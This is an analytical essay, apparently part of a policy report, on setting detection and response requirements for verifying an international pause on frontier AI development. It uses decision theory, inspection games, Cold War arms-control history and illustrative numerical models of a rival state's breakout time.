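The usual objection to expected cost is that nobody has the probabilities it requires. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with numerical probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* lists the situations Knight had in mind, and an AI breakout involves three of them: events with no known statistical frequency, events that are in some sense unique, and important decisions that people make only once.

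On one view, people reveal their probabilities by betting. Someone who would accept odds of two to one against an event, but no worse, is treating its probability as one third, even without any statistics. In 1954 Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes. On this view, officials who choose an inspection regime have already bet on the breakout time, and writing down the probability only makes that bet explicit.

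Ellsberg replied with a thought experiment about two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer the known urn when betting on red and also when betting on black. No single probability fits both preferences, because if red is less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, black must be more likely there.

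Ellsberg considered such people reasonable, but the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought they needed more practice applying Savage's conditions. People's choices about the urns show that they often don't act on a single probability, but not that a government would do better by doing the same.

Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this caution into a rule in 1989. The planner keeps a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each option's expected result under every distribution in the set, and judges the option by its worst expected result. Someone who thinks the unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls would value a bet on red at $30, because the worst case is 30 red balls. A bet on black is also worth $30, because its worst case is 70 red balls. Both are worth less than the $50 bet on the known urn, which matches what most people choose.

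The rule lies between expected cost and minimax. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as minimizing expected cost. Anderson and Zachary show that the rule becomes plain minimax if the set contains every possible distribution.

Suppose three teams estimate the rival's breakout time, with medians of 6 months, 12 months (the illustrative median) and 24 months. All three use lognormal curves with the same spread on the logarithmic scale, and the attempt probability stays at 10%.

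| Median breakout time | Expected cost of 2-month regime | Expected cost of 4-month regime | Expected cost of 10-month regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50.0 | 51.8 | 80.4 |
| 12 months | 41.8 | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| 24 months | 40.2 | 21.8 | 23.4 |
| Worst of the three | 50.0 | 51.8 | 80.4 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule selects the 2-month regime, whose worst-case expected cost is 50.0, compared with 51.8 for the next-best regime. Choosing the 2-month regime over that alternative lowers expected cost by 1.8 units if the fast team is right, but raises it by about 12 if the middle team is right and about 18 if the slow team is. If the planner instead gives the three curves equal weight, the 4-month regime has the lowest expected cost, about 34.5.

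The dispute affects how analysts should report their uncertainty. A planner who minimizes expected cost can replace a range of probabilities with its midpoint, as argued earlier, but one who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler needs the whole set of curves, because the choice depends on the fast team's curve.

### Testing regimes against many models

RAND, an American research institute, calls this kind of situation deep uncertainty. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, it occurs when the parties to a decision do not know or agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. In RAND's method, robust decision making, the participants start with a proposed decision, test it against many plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails, whereas the usual analysis starts with a forecast and then chooses.

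Applied to the three regimes, the method would give the planner a map of the conditions under which each one is cheapest.

| Median breakout time | 10-month regime is cheapest | 4-month regime is cheapest | 2-month regime is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Attempt probability below 3.0% | 3.0–9.2% | Above 9.2% |
| 12 months | Below 3.8% | 3.8–24.5% | Above 24.5% |
| 24 months | Below 8.9% | Above 8.9% | Never |

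Officials who can't agree on an exact attempt probability may still agree that it is between 4% and 9%. If so, they can choose the 4-month regime under either of the faster curves. Under the slow curve, the 10-month regime would have a lower expected cost, but by less than 7 units. If they disagree over whether the probability is 5% or 15%, the map shows that the fast team's estimate is worth checking first.

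Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on problems such as climate change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) makes a similar case for AI policy. It cites OECD scenarios in which AI progress to 2030 ranges from a plateau to continued acceleration. The OECD judged that the evidence could not rule any of them out, so the paper recommends policies that would work in all of them. Since then, METR's measurements have shown progress speeding up. A plateau is still possible, but a planner who tests a treaty against each scenario without weighting them can use that evidence only if it rules a scenario out.

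Manski gives a different argument for keeping several models. Researchers often choose one model from several that fit the evidence equally well, sometimes because it is simpler, and then make exact predictions from it. Manski calls this "incredible certitude". Climate science has several dozen modelling groups and no agreed way to identify the best model. In 2021, Manski and two colleagues proposed that policymakers treat each credible model as possibly correct and choose a policy by minimax regret across the models.

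The same method can be applied to the three teams' curves. The largest regret, measured in expected cost, is 18.4 for the 2-month regime, 1.8 for the 4-month regime and 30.4 for the 10-month regime. Minimax regret therefore favours the 4-month regime, whose expected cost is at most 1.8 above the lowest available under any of the curves. It favoured the 2-month regime earlier because very fast breakouts counted in full however unlikely they were, whereas here they are weighted by the probability each curve gives them.

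Manski also shows that minimax regret can lead to a mix of two options. Suppose inspectors can assign each region of a country one of two methods for finding hidden data centres. Electricity monitoring would find between 20% and 80% of them, and chip tracing between 40% and 50%. Under minimax, the inspectors would use chip tracing everywhere because it would find at least 40%, compared with 20% for electricity monitoring. Under minimax regret, they would use chip tracing in 43% of regions and electricity monitoring in the rest. They would then fall at most about 17 percentage points short of the better method, compared with 30 using only electricity monitoring and 40 using only chip tracing.

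All these methods depend on someone's choice of models. If the fast team had not taken part, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would have led to the 4-month regime. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of very few scenarios. They prove that when a planner sets a single quantity, such as a deadline, and the cost in each scenario has one low point, at most two scenarios determine the answer.

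The percentile rule's costs have this shape. Suppose that overestimating breakout time by a month costs nine times as much as underestimating it by a month, and the planner considers times from 1 to 60 months. Minimax regret gives a planning figure of 6.9 months, where the two extremes have equal regret. The times in between don't affect the figure. If someone argues that breakout could take 120 months and the planner extends the range to include it, the figure rises to 12.9 months, although the illustrative curve gives less than a 0.4% chance of a breakout that slow.

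Manski acknowledges that choosing the set of possibilities is a judgement and calls it a "meta-decision". He says researchers should base the set on evidence and credible theory, while society decides how to value the outcomes. This division is useful for a treaty, but researchers still have to judge which possibilities to include.

Robust decision making means choosing an option that does well enough across many futures, so it also needs a standard of success. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) compares several ways of making this rule precise. The definition of "well enough" can change which regime looks better. If it means an expected cost of at most 35, the 4-month regime succeeds on two of the three curves and the 2-month regime on none. If it means at most 51, the 2-month regime succeeds on all three and the 4-month regime on only two.

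### An attempt probability that depends on the regime

The calculations so far keep the attempt probability at 10% under every regime. Anderson and Zachary make the same kind of assumption, that a decision doesn't change the scenarios that follow it. But a rival can read the treaty before deciding whether to break it, so the attempt probability may depend on the regime.

Suppose the rival believes the illustrative curve and would lose half as much from getting caught as it would gain from a successful breakout. It then has reason to try only if its chance of success is above one in three. Only the 10-month regime gives it that chance, at 42%. The expected costs of the 2-, 4- and 10-month regimes become 40, 20 and 424, so the 4-month regime is clearly best. If the rival's loss from getting caught were only a twentieth of its gain from success, it would try whenever its chance was above about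 5%. The expected costs would then be 40, 120 and 424, and the 2-month regime would be best.

Game theorists have studied this relationship since the Cold War. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) treats a violation as a strategic choice and looks for inspection schemes that ideally make legal behaviour the better option. These models calculate the probability of a violation instead of taking it as an input.

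von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives formulas for an inspector with fewer visits than there are periods to cover. Take two periods and one visit, and suppose that getting caught would cost a state as much as a successful violation would gain. The inspector should visit in the first period with probability one third, and the state violates in the first period with the same probability. If the inspector has already used the visit, an honest first period gives no protection in the second, because the state can then cheat without risk. The total chance of a violation is 5/9, or about 56%. Raising the penalty to four times the gain lowers it to about 31%.

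The inspector can do better by committing publicly to the same random schedule. Von Stengel finds that the state then behaves legally as long as inspections remain. In the two-period example, the inspector uses the single visit in the first period one time in three, and the state would cheat only after seeing this happen. Inspectors should therefore avoid letting a rival know that they have no visits left.

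*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that verification can stabilize an agreement by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers the expected value of defecting. Very intrusive inspections might destabilize the agreement if the rival fears that they are preparation for an attack. Analysts should therefore estimate the probability of a breakout attempt separately for each verification regime.

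The rival may also know its own breakout time better than the analysts do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it wants to break out, but it will try only if it knows it can beat the regime. The curve gives a 10% chance of success under the 4-month regime, so the chance of an attempt is 1%, and every attempt succeeds. The expected cost is still 30. But a planner who multiplied the 1% chance of an attempt by the curve's 10% again would put the residual risk at 0.1%, a tenth of its true value.

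## Turning the range into detection and response requirements

Whatever rule a government uses to choose a regime, its inspectors need to know how quickly they must detect a violation, and its ministers need to know how quickly they must respond. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable before using the breakout estimate to set these deadlines, because no real inspection system reduces the risk to zero.

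### Adequate and effective verification

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes two standards American officials have used to judge whether an arms treaty can be verified. In the 1970s, during talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if it was highly confident it could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration found this too lax and asked for "effective" verification. It also wanted to detect violations with no military importance, because a rival that broke treaties at will would do political damage. Woolf finds that, in practice, officials defending a treaty before the Senate applied much the same test under either name.

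Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when the talks on intermediate-range missiles began, explained that test in a December 1987 speech, a copy of which is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory, but said it couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to fire them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. A hidden missile would therefore be of little military use, and the United States would detect a useful force "in time to respond as necessary". By this test, a treaty can survive some undetected cheating as long as the other side responds before the cheater can benefit.

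An AI agreement has to meet the same test, but violations are harder to observe. A state could copy a forbidden model onto a few disks and use it without exercises or bases. Inspectors may therefore see little once the breakout is complete, so most of the evidence has to come from the months before.

Nitze's test also doesn't specify how likely timely detection must be. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), asks whether monitors of underground nuclear tests should have a 90% chance of detecting a test, or whether 30% would be enough to deter a cheat. It concludes that there is no objective answer, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and what each would gain or lose.

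The chapter also shows how a reasonable tolerance can become indefensible in public. One proposal for a ban on producing nuclear explosives would have accepted monitoring that missed secret production of up to 1% of the American stockpile a year. Production on that scale would hardly alter the military balance, but it would supply at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, thought that a president who accepted this would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times. Brown had once defended "adequate" verification to a senator, who asked whether Mrs Brown would be content with an "adequately faithful" husband, and he replied that it would depend on the alternative. For an AI agreement, the alternative may be a race with no inspections, and a 5% residual risk is easier to accept when compared with that instead of with perfect safety.

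### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from seismology.

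The negotiating record supports this. In January the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko asked how many inspections the United States would give up in return for data from automatic seismic stations. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator William Foster doubted that an exact formula existed and said political judgements came into play. He pointed out that the United States had halved the number of inspections it demanded since 1959 as the technology improved. Fedorenko took this as proof that the earlier number had no foundation.

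Foster's practical argument against three was that inspectors would need to keep one visit in reserve until almost the end of the year, leaving only two for the rest of it. That supports allowing more than three visits but doesn't explain why seven would be enough. Suppose instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year (an invented number) and one was a bomb test. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 4% chance of visiting the right one with three visits and a 10% chance with seven. They would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but this kind of calculation could not show how high a chance was enough.

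The State Department's *Editorial Note* recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether in July. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

### From residual risk to detection time

Once officials have chosen a residual risk, a formula in Gan's model converts it into a speed of detection. In the model, evidence of a secret advance arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The leader can use the evidence only if it arrives within the response window, w, which is the time the cheat needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. The chance of a finding in time is

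1 − e^(−mw)

In any short stretch of time, the chance of finding nothing is slightly below one. Multiplying those chances together over the whole window gives e^(−mw), the chance that the cheat succeeds. The average wait for a finding is 1/m months. If m is 0.25, inspectors need four months on average, and over a 12-month window they have a 5% chance of finding nothing. To hold the residual risk of an attempt to b, monitoring therefore needs

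m ≥ ln(1/b) ÷ w

For a residual risk of 5%, ln(1/b) is about 3, so the mean detection time can be at most a third of the window.

Deterrence requires only the 32% chance of timely detection mentioned earlier. Gan's payoffs are 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for a race, so cheating and honesty are equally attractive when the chance of getting caught is (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. With a 12-month window, cheating would still be unprofitable if inspectors took 31 months on average to find a violation.

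That 32% is close to SIPRI's 30%, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reaches a similar figure through a different calculation. In its example, an agreement is stable as long as a state that cheats first has less than a 74% chance of winning the race that follows, or more than a 26% chance of not winning it. The resemblance is weak evidence because each threshold depends on assumed values. If a successful breakout in Gan's example were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 50% chance of detection. If winning the race were worth twice as much as cooperating, instead of one and a half times, the 74% would fall to about 56%.

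The window also shrinks as computing power grows. The last column of the table applies Gan's formula to a residual risk of 5%.

| Months into the pause | Gan's response window (months) | Mean detection time that deters (months) | Mean detection time for 5% residual risk (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.9 |

A fixed standard therefore goes out of date. Suppose a treaty requires detection within a year and the rival starts cheating in month 12. Inspectors who find out ten months later have met the requirement, but the rival has already been ahead of the leader for more than a month. Keeping up also gets more expensive, which is why cooperation in Gan's main example stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would stop being worthwhile after month 10.9.

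Gan assumes the payoffs, monitoring costs and rates of AI progress, and the dates depend on these assumptions. SIPRI's chapter calls the simplifications in such games "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems, which is a good reason not to treat 32% or month 18.9 as forecasts. The formula for residual risk is more robust because it involves no payoffs, but it assumes that findings arrive at a steady rate from the first day, that they are always true, and that the window is a single known number.

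### Using the whole range

The illustrative estimate gives a range instead of a single window. The results below come from putting this estimate into Gan's formula and are not Gan's own. The calculation at first assumes that the violation starts on the day of the decision and that the response is instant.

A 5% residual risk requires a mean detection time of about 4 months if breakout takes 12 months, and about 1.3 months if breakout takes 4. To use the whole range, analysts calculate the cheat's chance of success, e^(−mT), for each breakout time T, weight it by the probability of that time, and add the results. This weighted average is 5% when m is about 0.45, which corresponds to a mean detection time of about 2.2 months.

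At that rate, a 12-month breakout has less than a 1% chance of success, and a 4-month breakout has about a 17% chance. The fastest quarter of breakouts accounts for about nine-tenths of the residual risk. If inspectors planned on the 12-month median, and so took an average of 4 months to detect a breakout, the residual risk would be 12%, above the 5% limit. If they planned on the 10th percentile, the risk would be 1.8%, but they would need about two-thirds more findings a month than the 5% limit requires.

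Planning on a single breakout time of 6.7 months, the 25th percentile, would give the same mean detection time of 2.2 months. The less risk a government accepts, the lower that percentile becomes and the more its inspection timetable depends on the shortest breakout times in the distribution. For a residual risk of 1%, the mean detection time has to fall to about one month, which corresponds to planning on 4.7 months, roughly the 14th percentile.

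Deterrence depends much less on the range if the rival is as uncertain as the analysts. At the detection rate that deters a rival with a 12-month window from cheating, averaging over the illustrative estimate lowers the chance of a successful breakout only from 68% to 64%. But at the same rate, a rival that knows it can break out in 4 months would face only a 12% chance of getting caught in time, and on Gan's payoffs it would cheat.

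Using the whole range also makes a 5% limit harder to meet. With a single 12-month window, meeting it took about 4.5 times as much monitoring as either country in Gan's example would accept. With the whole range, it takes a rate of 0.45, which is about eight times what either would accept.

### Why subtracting medians misleads

Suppose breakout takes a median of 12 months, detection takes a median of 4, and the response always takes 2. Subtracting detection and response from breakout leaves a margin of 6 months, but about 27% of attempts would still succeed under Gan's assumption about how findings arrive and the illustrative range of breakout times.

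The subtraction combines a typical breakout with a typical detection, but an agreement can fail when a fairly fast breakout coincides with a fairly slow detection. For example, if a breakout takes 7 months, detection takes 6 months instead of 4, and the response takes 2, the countermeasure arrives a month too late. Both the breakout and detection times in this example are well inside the range. Even if detection always took exactly 4 months, 21% of breakouts would finish within the 6 months needed for detection and response. Variation in detection time adds the other 6 percentage points of risk. Analysts should therefore calculate the margin for each simulated breakout and count how many margins are negative.

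### The cost of a slow response

A response delay makes some breakouts too fast to stop, however good the inspectors are, and leaves less time to detect the others. With a 2-month delay, the 1.8% of breakouts that take less than 2 months succeed even if inspectors find them on the first day. Inspectors then have to hold the risk from slower breakouts to the remaining 3.2 points of the 5% allowed, with two months less to detect each one.

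| Response delay (months) | Breakouts no detection could stop | Mean detection time needed for 5% (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 5% | Instant detection |

If the government kept the original 2.2-month mean detection time and ignored the delay, the total risk would be about 12%. A covert project that gives off no detectable signs for its first two months has the same effect as a 2-month response delay.

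The open route, where nearly everything depends on the response, allows even less time. On the illustrative figures, the 5th percentile for an open breakout is about 12 days. A government that accepted a 5% residual risk would have little time for debate, because its countermeasure would need to take effect within those 12 days.

Governments can also fail to respond. Woolf recalls that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties with the Soviet Union because they believed the United States lacked the military means or the political will to respond to violations, however well it monitored compliance. If there is a 10% chance that ministers would do nothing, the residual risk is above 10% even with perfect detection.

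### How many alarms are real

Gan leaves false findings out of the model and notes that they could make an agreement harder to keep. Suppose the rival has a 5% chance of attempting a breakout in any year, and inspectors have a 90% chance of raising the alarm if it does and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't.

In 1,000 such years, the rival would make 50 attempts and inspectors would detect 45 of them. In the other 950 years, inspectors would raise 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about one in three, would be real.

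This share depends as much on how likely the rival is to cheat as on how accurate the inspectors are. With a 1% attempt probability, only about one in twelve of the same inspectors' alarms would be real. So the better a treaty deters cheating, the less believable its alarms become. With a 5% attempt probability, cutting the false alarm rate to 5% a year would make about half of the alarms real. But detecting violations faster usually means reacting to weaker signs, which raises the false alarm rate.

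With a one-in-three chance that an alarm is real, a response makes sense only if the harm it would prevent is more than about twice the harm it would do when the alarm is false. Asking for an explanation or an extra inspection easily meets that condition, but bombing a data centre or restarting one's own programme may not. Inspectors can make alarms more reliable by adding a second, independent check. If it is as accurate as the first, an alarm confirmed by both is real about 81% of the time. However, the two checks together catch 81% of attempts instead of 90%, and if the second takes a month, the required mean detection time falls from 2.2 months to 1.6.

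This is a reason for graded responses that begin before anyone is sure. In the sequence Woolf describes for nuclear treaties, a government raises its concern, lets the other side explain or correct the violation, then changes its own forces, and in the extreme case abandons the treaty. Under an AI agreement, ministers could start preparing the restart at the first alarm and give the order only after the second check. Preparation and checking would then overlap, so the month-long second check need not add a month to the total. In Daley's outline of a US–Chinese monitoring agreement, the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which would avoid some later argument.

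Officials also need to decide which violations deserve an alarm. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, separates monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, which is a judgement made at the political level. SIPRI's chapter favours judging violations by their military significance, partly because this is less prone to false alarms than enforcing every clause. An AI agreement could similarly distinguish a failure to declare 50 chips from a failure to declare a building full of them. But undeclared batches of 50 chips at different sites may belong to the same project, so inspectors still have to record small violations.

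### Remedies for a thin margin

Suppose a regime has a mean detection time of 2.2 months and a response delay of 2 months. About 12% of attempted breakouts would then succeed. The table shows how that risk changes if the planner adjusts only one factor. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Response delay cut from 2 months to 1 | 8% |
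| Mean detection time cut from 2.2 months to 1.1 | 6% |
| Response delay removed | 5% |
| Every breakout time doubled | 3% |
| Spread of the estimate halved, median still 12 months | 4% |
| Spread of the estimate halved, median now 6 months | 23% |

**Faster detection.** If detection methods are independent, their rates add. If site inspections would find a covert project in 4 months on average (a rate of 0.25 per month) and whistleblowers would expose it in 5 (0.2 per month), the combined rate is 0.45 per month and the mean detection time is 2.2 months. A project with 100 staff would produce that whistleblowing rate if each person had a 0.2% chance of coming forward in any month. The combined rate is too high if the methods aren't independent, and they may not be, because a government that hides buildings well probably also watches its engineers well.

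*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 methods of checking compliance, with a separate group for finding covert projects. Some need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year. The programmes would offer asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and the interviews would take place on neutral ground. An AI system that inspected sensitive data and reported only the conclusion would take an estimated one to four years. Under the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, halving the mean detection time doubles the cost. Better analysis of monitoring data would also worsen the exposure of secrets that Daley warns about.

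**Prepared responses.** A government can shorten its own response without the rival's consent, so it makes sense to start there. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile about four months earlier for each month of delay in restarting, moving from month 18.9 to 14.8 and then to 10.9. Barnett and Scher include among their open questions what an emergency plan for governments and AI projects should contain, so there is no settled model to copy.

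Computer chips could carry out part of the response. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that lock themselves unless the parties regularly approve an update, perhaps once a month at first. If one party withheld its approval after a violation, every declared chip would stop within a month. That might be too slow for an open breakout that allows only 12 days, so the approvals would have to expire sooner. A state could also exploit the mechanism by secretly bypassing the lock on its own chips, then withholding approval to disable everyone else's. Hidden chips without the lock would keep running.

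A prepared response deters a rival only if the rival believes the government would use it. Gan tests this with the higher risks in the AI scenario on which the model is based, where a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4. A response that doesn't risk a catastrophe, such as locking chips or cutting off supplies, could be credible from the start.

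Doubling every breakout time reduces risk exactly as much as halving both the detection time and the response delay, because risk depends only on the ratios between these times. In the earlier simulation, cutting the rival's hidden chips to a quarter roughly doubles the time a covert breakout takes. If making both sides give up their strongest models doubled the leader's time to the finish line from 4 months to 8, the typical covert breakout would also take roughly twice as long, about 23 months instead of 12. But inspectors can't easily prove that nobody kept a copy of a model, and one copy would undo the gain.

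Better security lengthens breakout time too. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The gains are modest, and Gan does not estimate what the measures would cost.

If better information halved the spread of the illustrative estimate on a logarithmic scale and left the median at 12 months, the 10th percentile would rise from 4 months to about 7, and the calculated risk would fall from 12% to 4%. Halving the spread would take much more than a count of the rival's chips, which barely narrowed the interval in the earlier simulation.

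Information helps because officials can act on it, by tightening inspections if the rival turns out to be fast and relaxing them if it turns out to be slow. Unlike the other remedies, it doesn't slow the rival. Evidence that narrowed the estimate around 6 months would raise the calculated risk to 23%, but if the analysts' curve is calibrated and the regime stays the same, the average risk across all possible findings is still the original 12%. A treaty that fixes its inspection schedule for a decade therefore loses most of the benefit of better information.

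The parties can also extend an agreement without changing the breakout time, by making the agreement more valuable. If both sides in Gan's example commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because each country gains more from honesty and will pay for more monitoring.

### A procedure with review dates

A government could turn a breakout range into requirements as follows.

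1. Define the capability that ends a breakout, and estimate separate curves for the open and covert routes.
2. Have a named official set the acceptable chance that an attempt succeeds, and publish what it means per year. With a 5% chance of an attempt each year, a 5% limit per attempt means one successful breakout in about 400 years.
3. Rehearse the response, timing it from the moment usable evidence reaches ministers until the countermeasure takes effect. Read off each curve the share of breakouts that would finish within that time. If the share exceeds the limit, shorten the response before spending more on inspectors, because no inspector can make up for it.
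4. Find the mean detection time that keeps the average risk over the whole covert curve within the limit. Include any months in which a project would give off no signs.
5. Test whether inspectors can meet that time by having a team hide a project from them. Record their false alarms as well as their misses, and match each level of evidence to a response.
6. If the requirement costs too much, compare the remedies by how much risk each removes for its cost. If none is affordable, the official has to raise the limit openly or reject the treaty, and shouldn't ask the analysts for a longer breakout time.
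7. Set the date on which all of this will be done again.

The interval between reviews should depend on how fast breakout time is shrinking. The 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which Finke considers perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI, had a 15-year term and allowed 5-year extensions. Missiles and submarines changed slowly enough for intervals that long, but in Gan's model the response window shrinks by more than half in two years.

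If the whole illustrative curve shrinks at the same rate as Gan's window, and inspectors keep the original mean detection time of 2.2 months with an instant response, the residual risk rises from 5% to 6.5% after six months and 8.6% after a year. After two years it reaches 15%, triple the original level. A review every six months would therefore keep the increase between reviews small.

Planners can remove even that drift by setting each period's standard for the end of the period, when breakout is fastest. The required mean detection time would be about 1.9 months for the first half-year, 1.6 for the second, 1.3 for the third and 1.1 for the fourth. If the treaty included this schedule from the start, the parties wouldn't have to negotiate a new standard every six months, and they could use the reviews to correct the schedule. Events such as the theft of a leading model or the discovery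 of a much more efficient training method should trigger an immediate review. If a review shows that inspectors can't meet the next standard, the parties still have time to reduce the number of chips or end the pause earlier.
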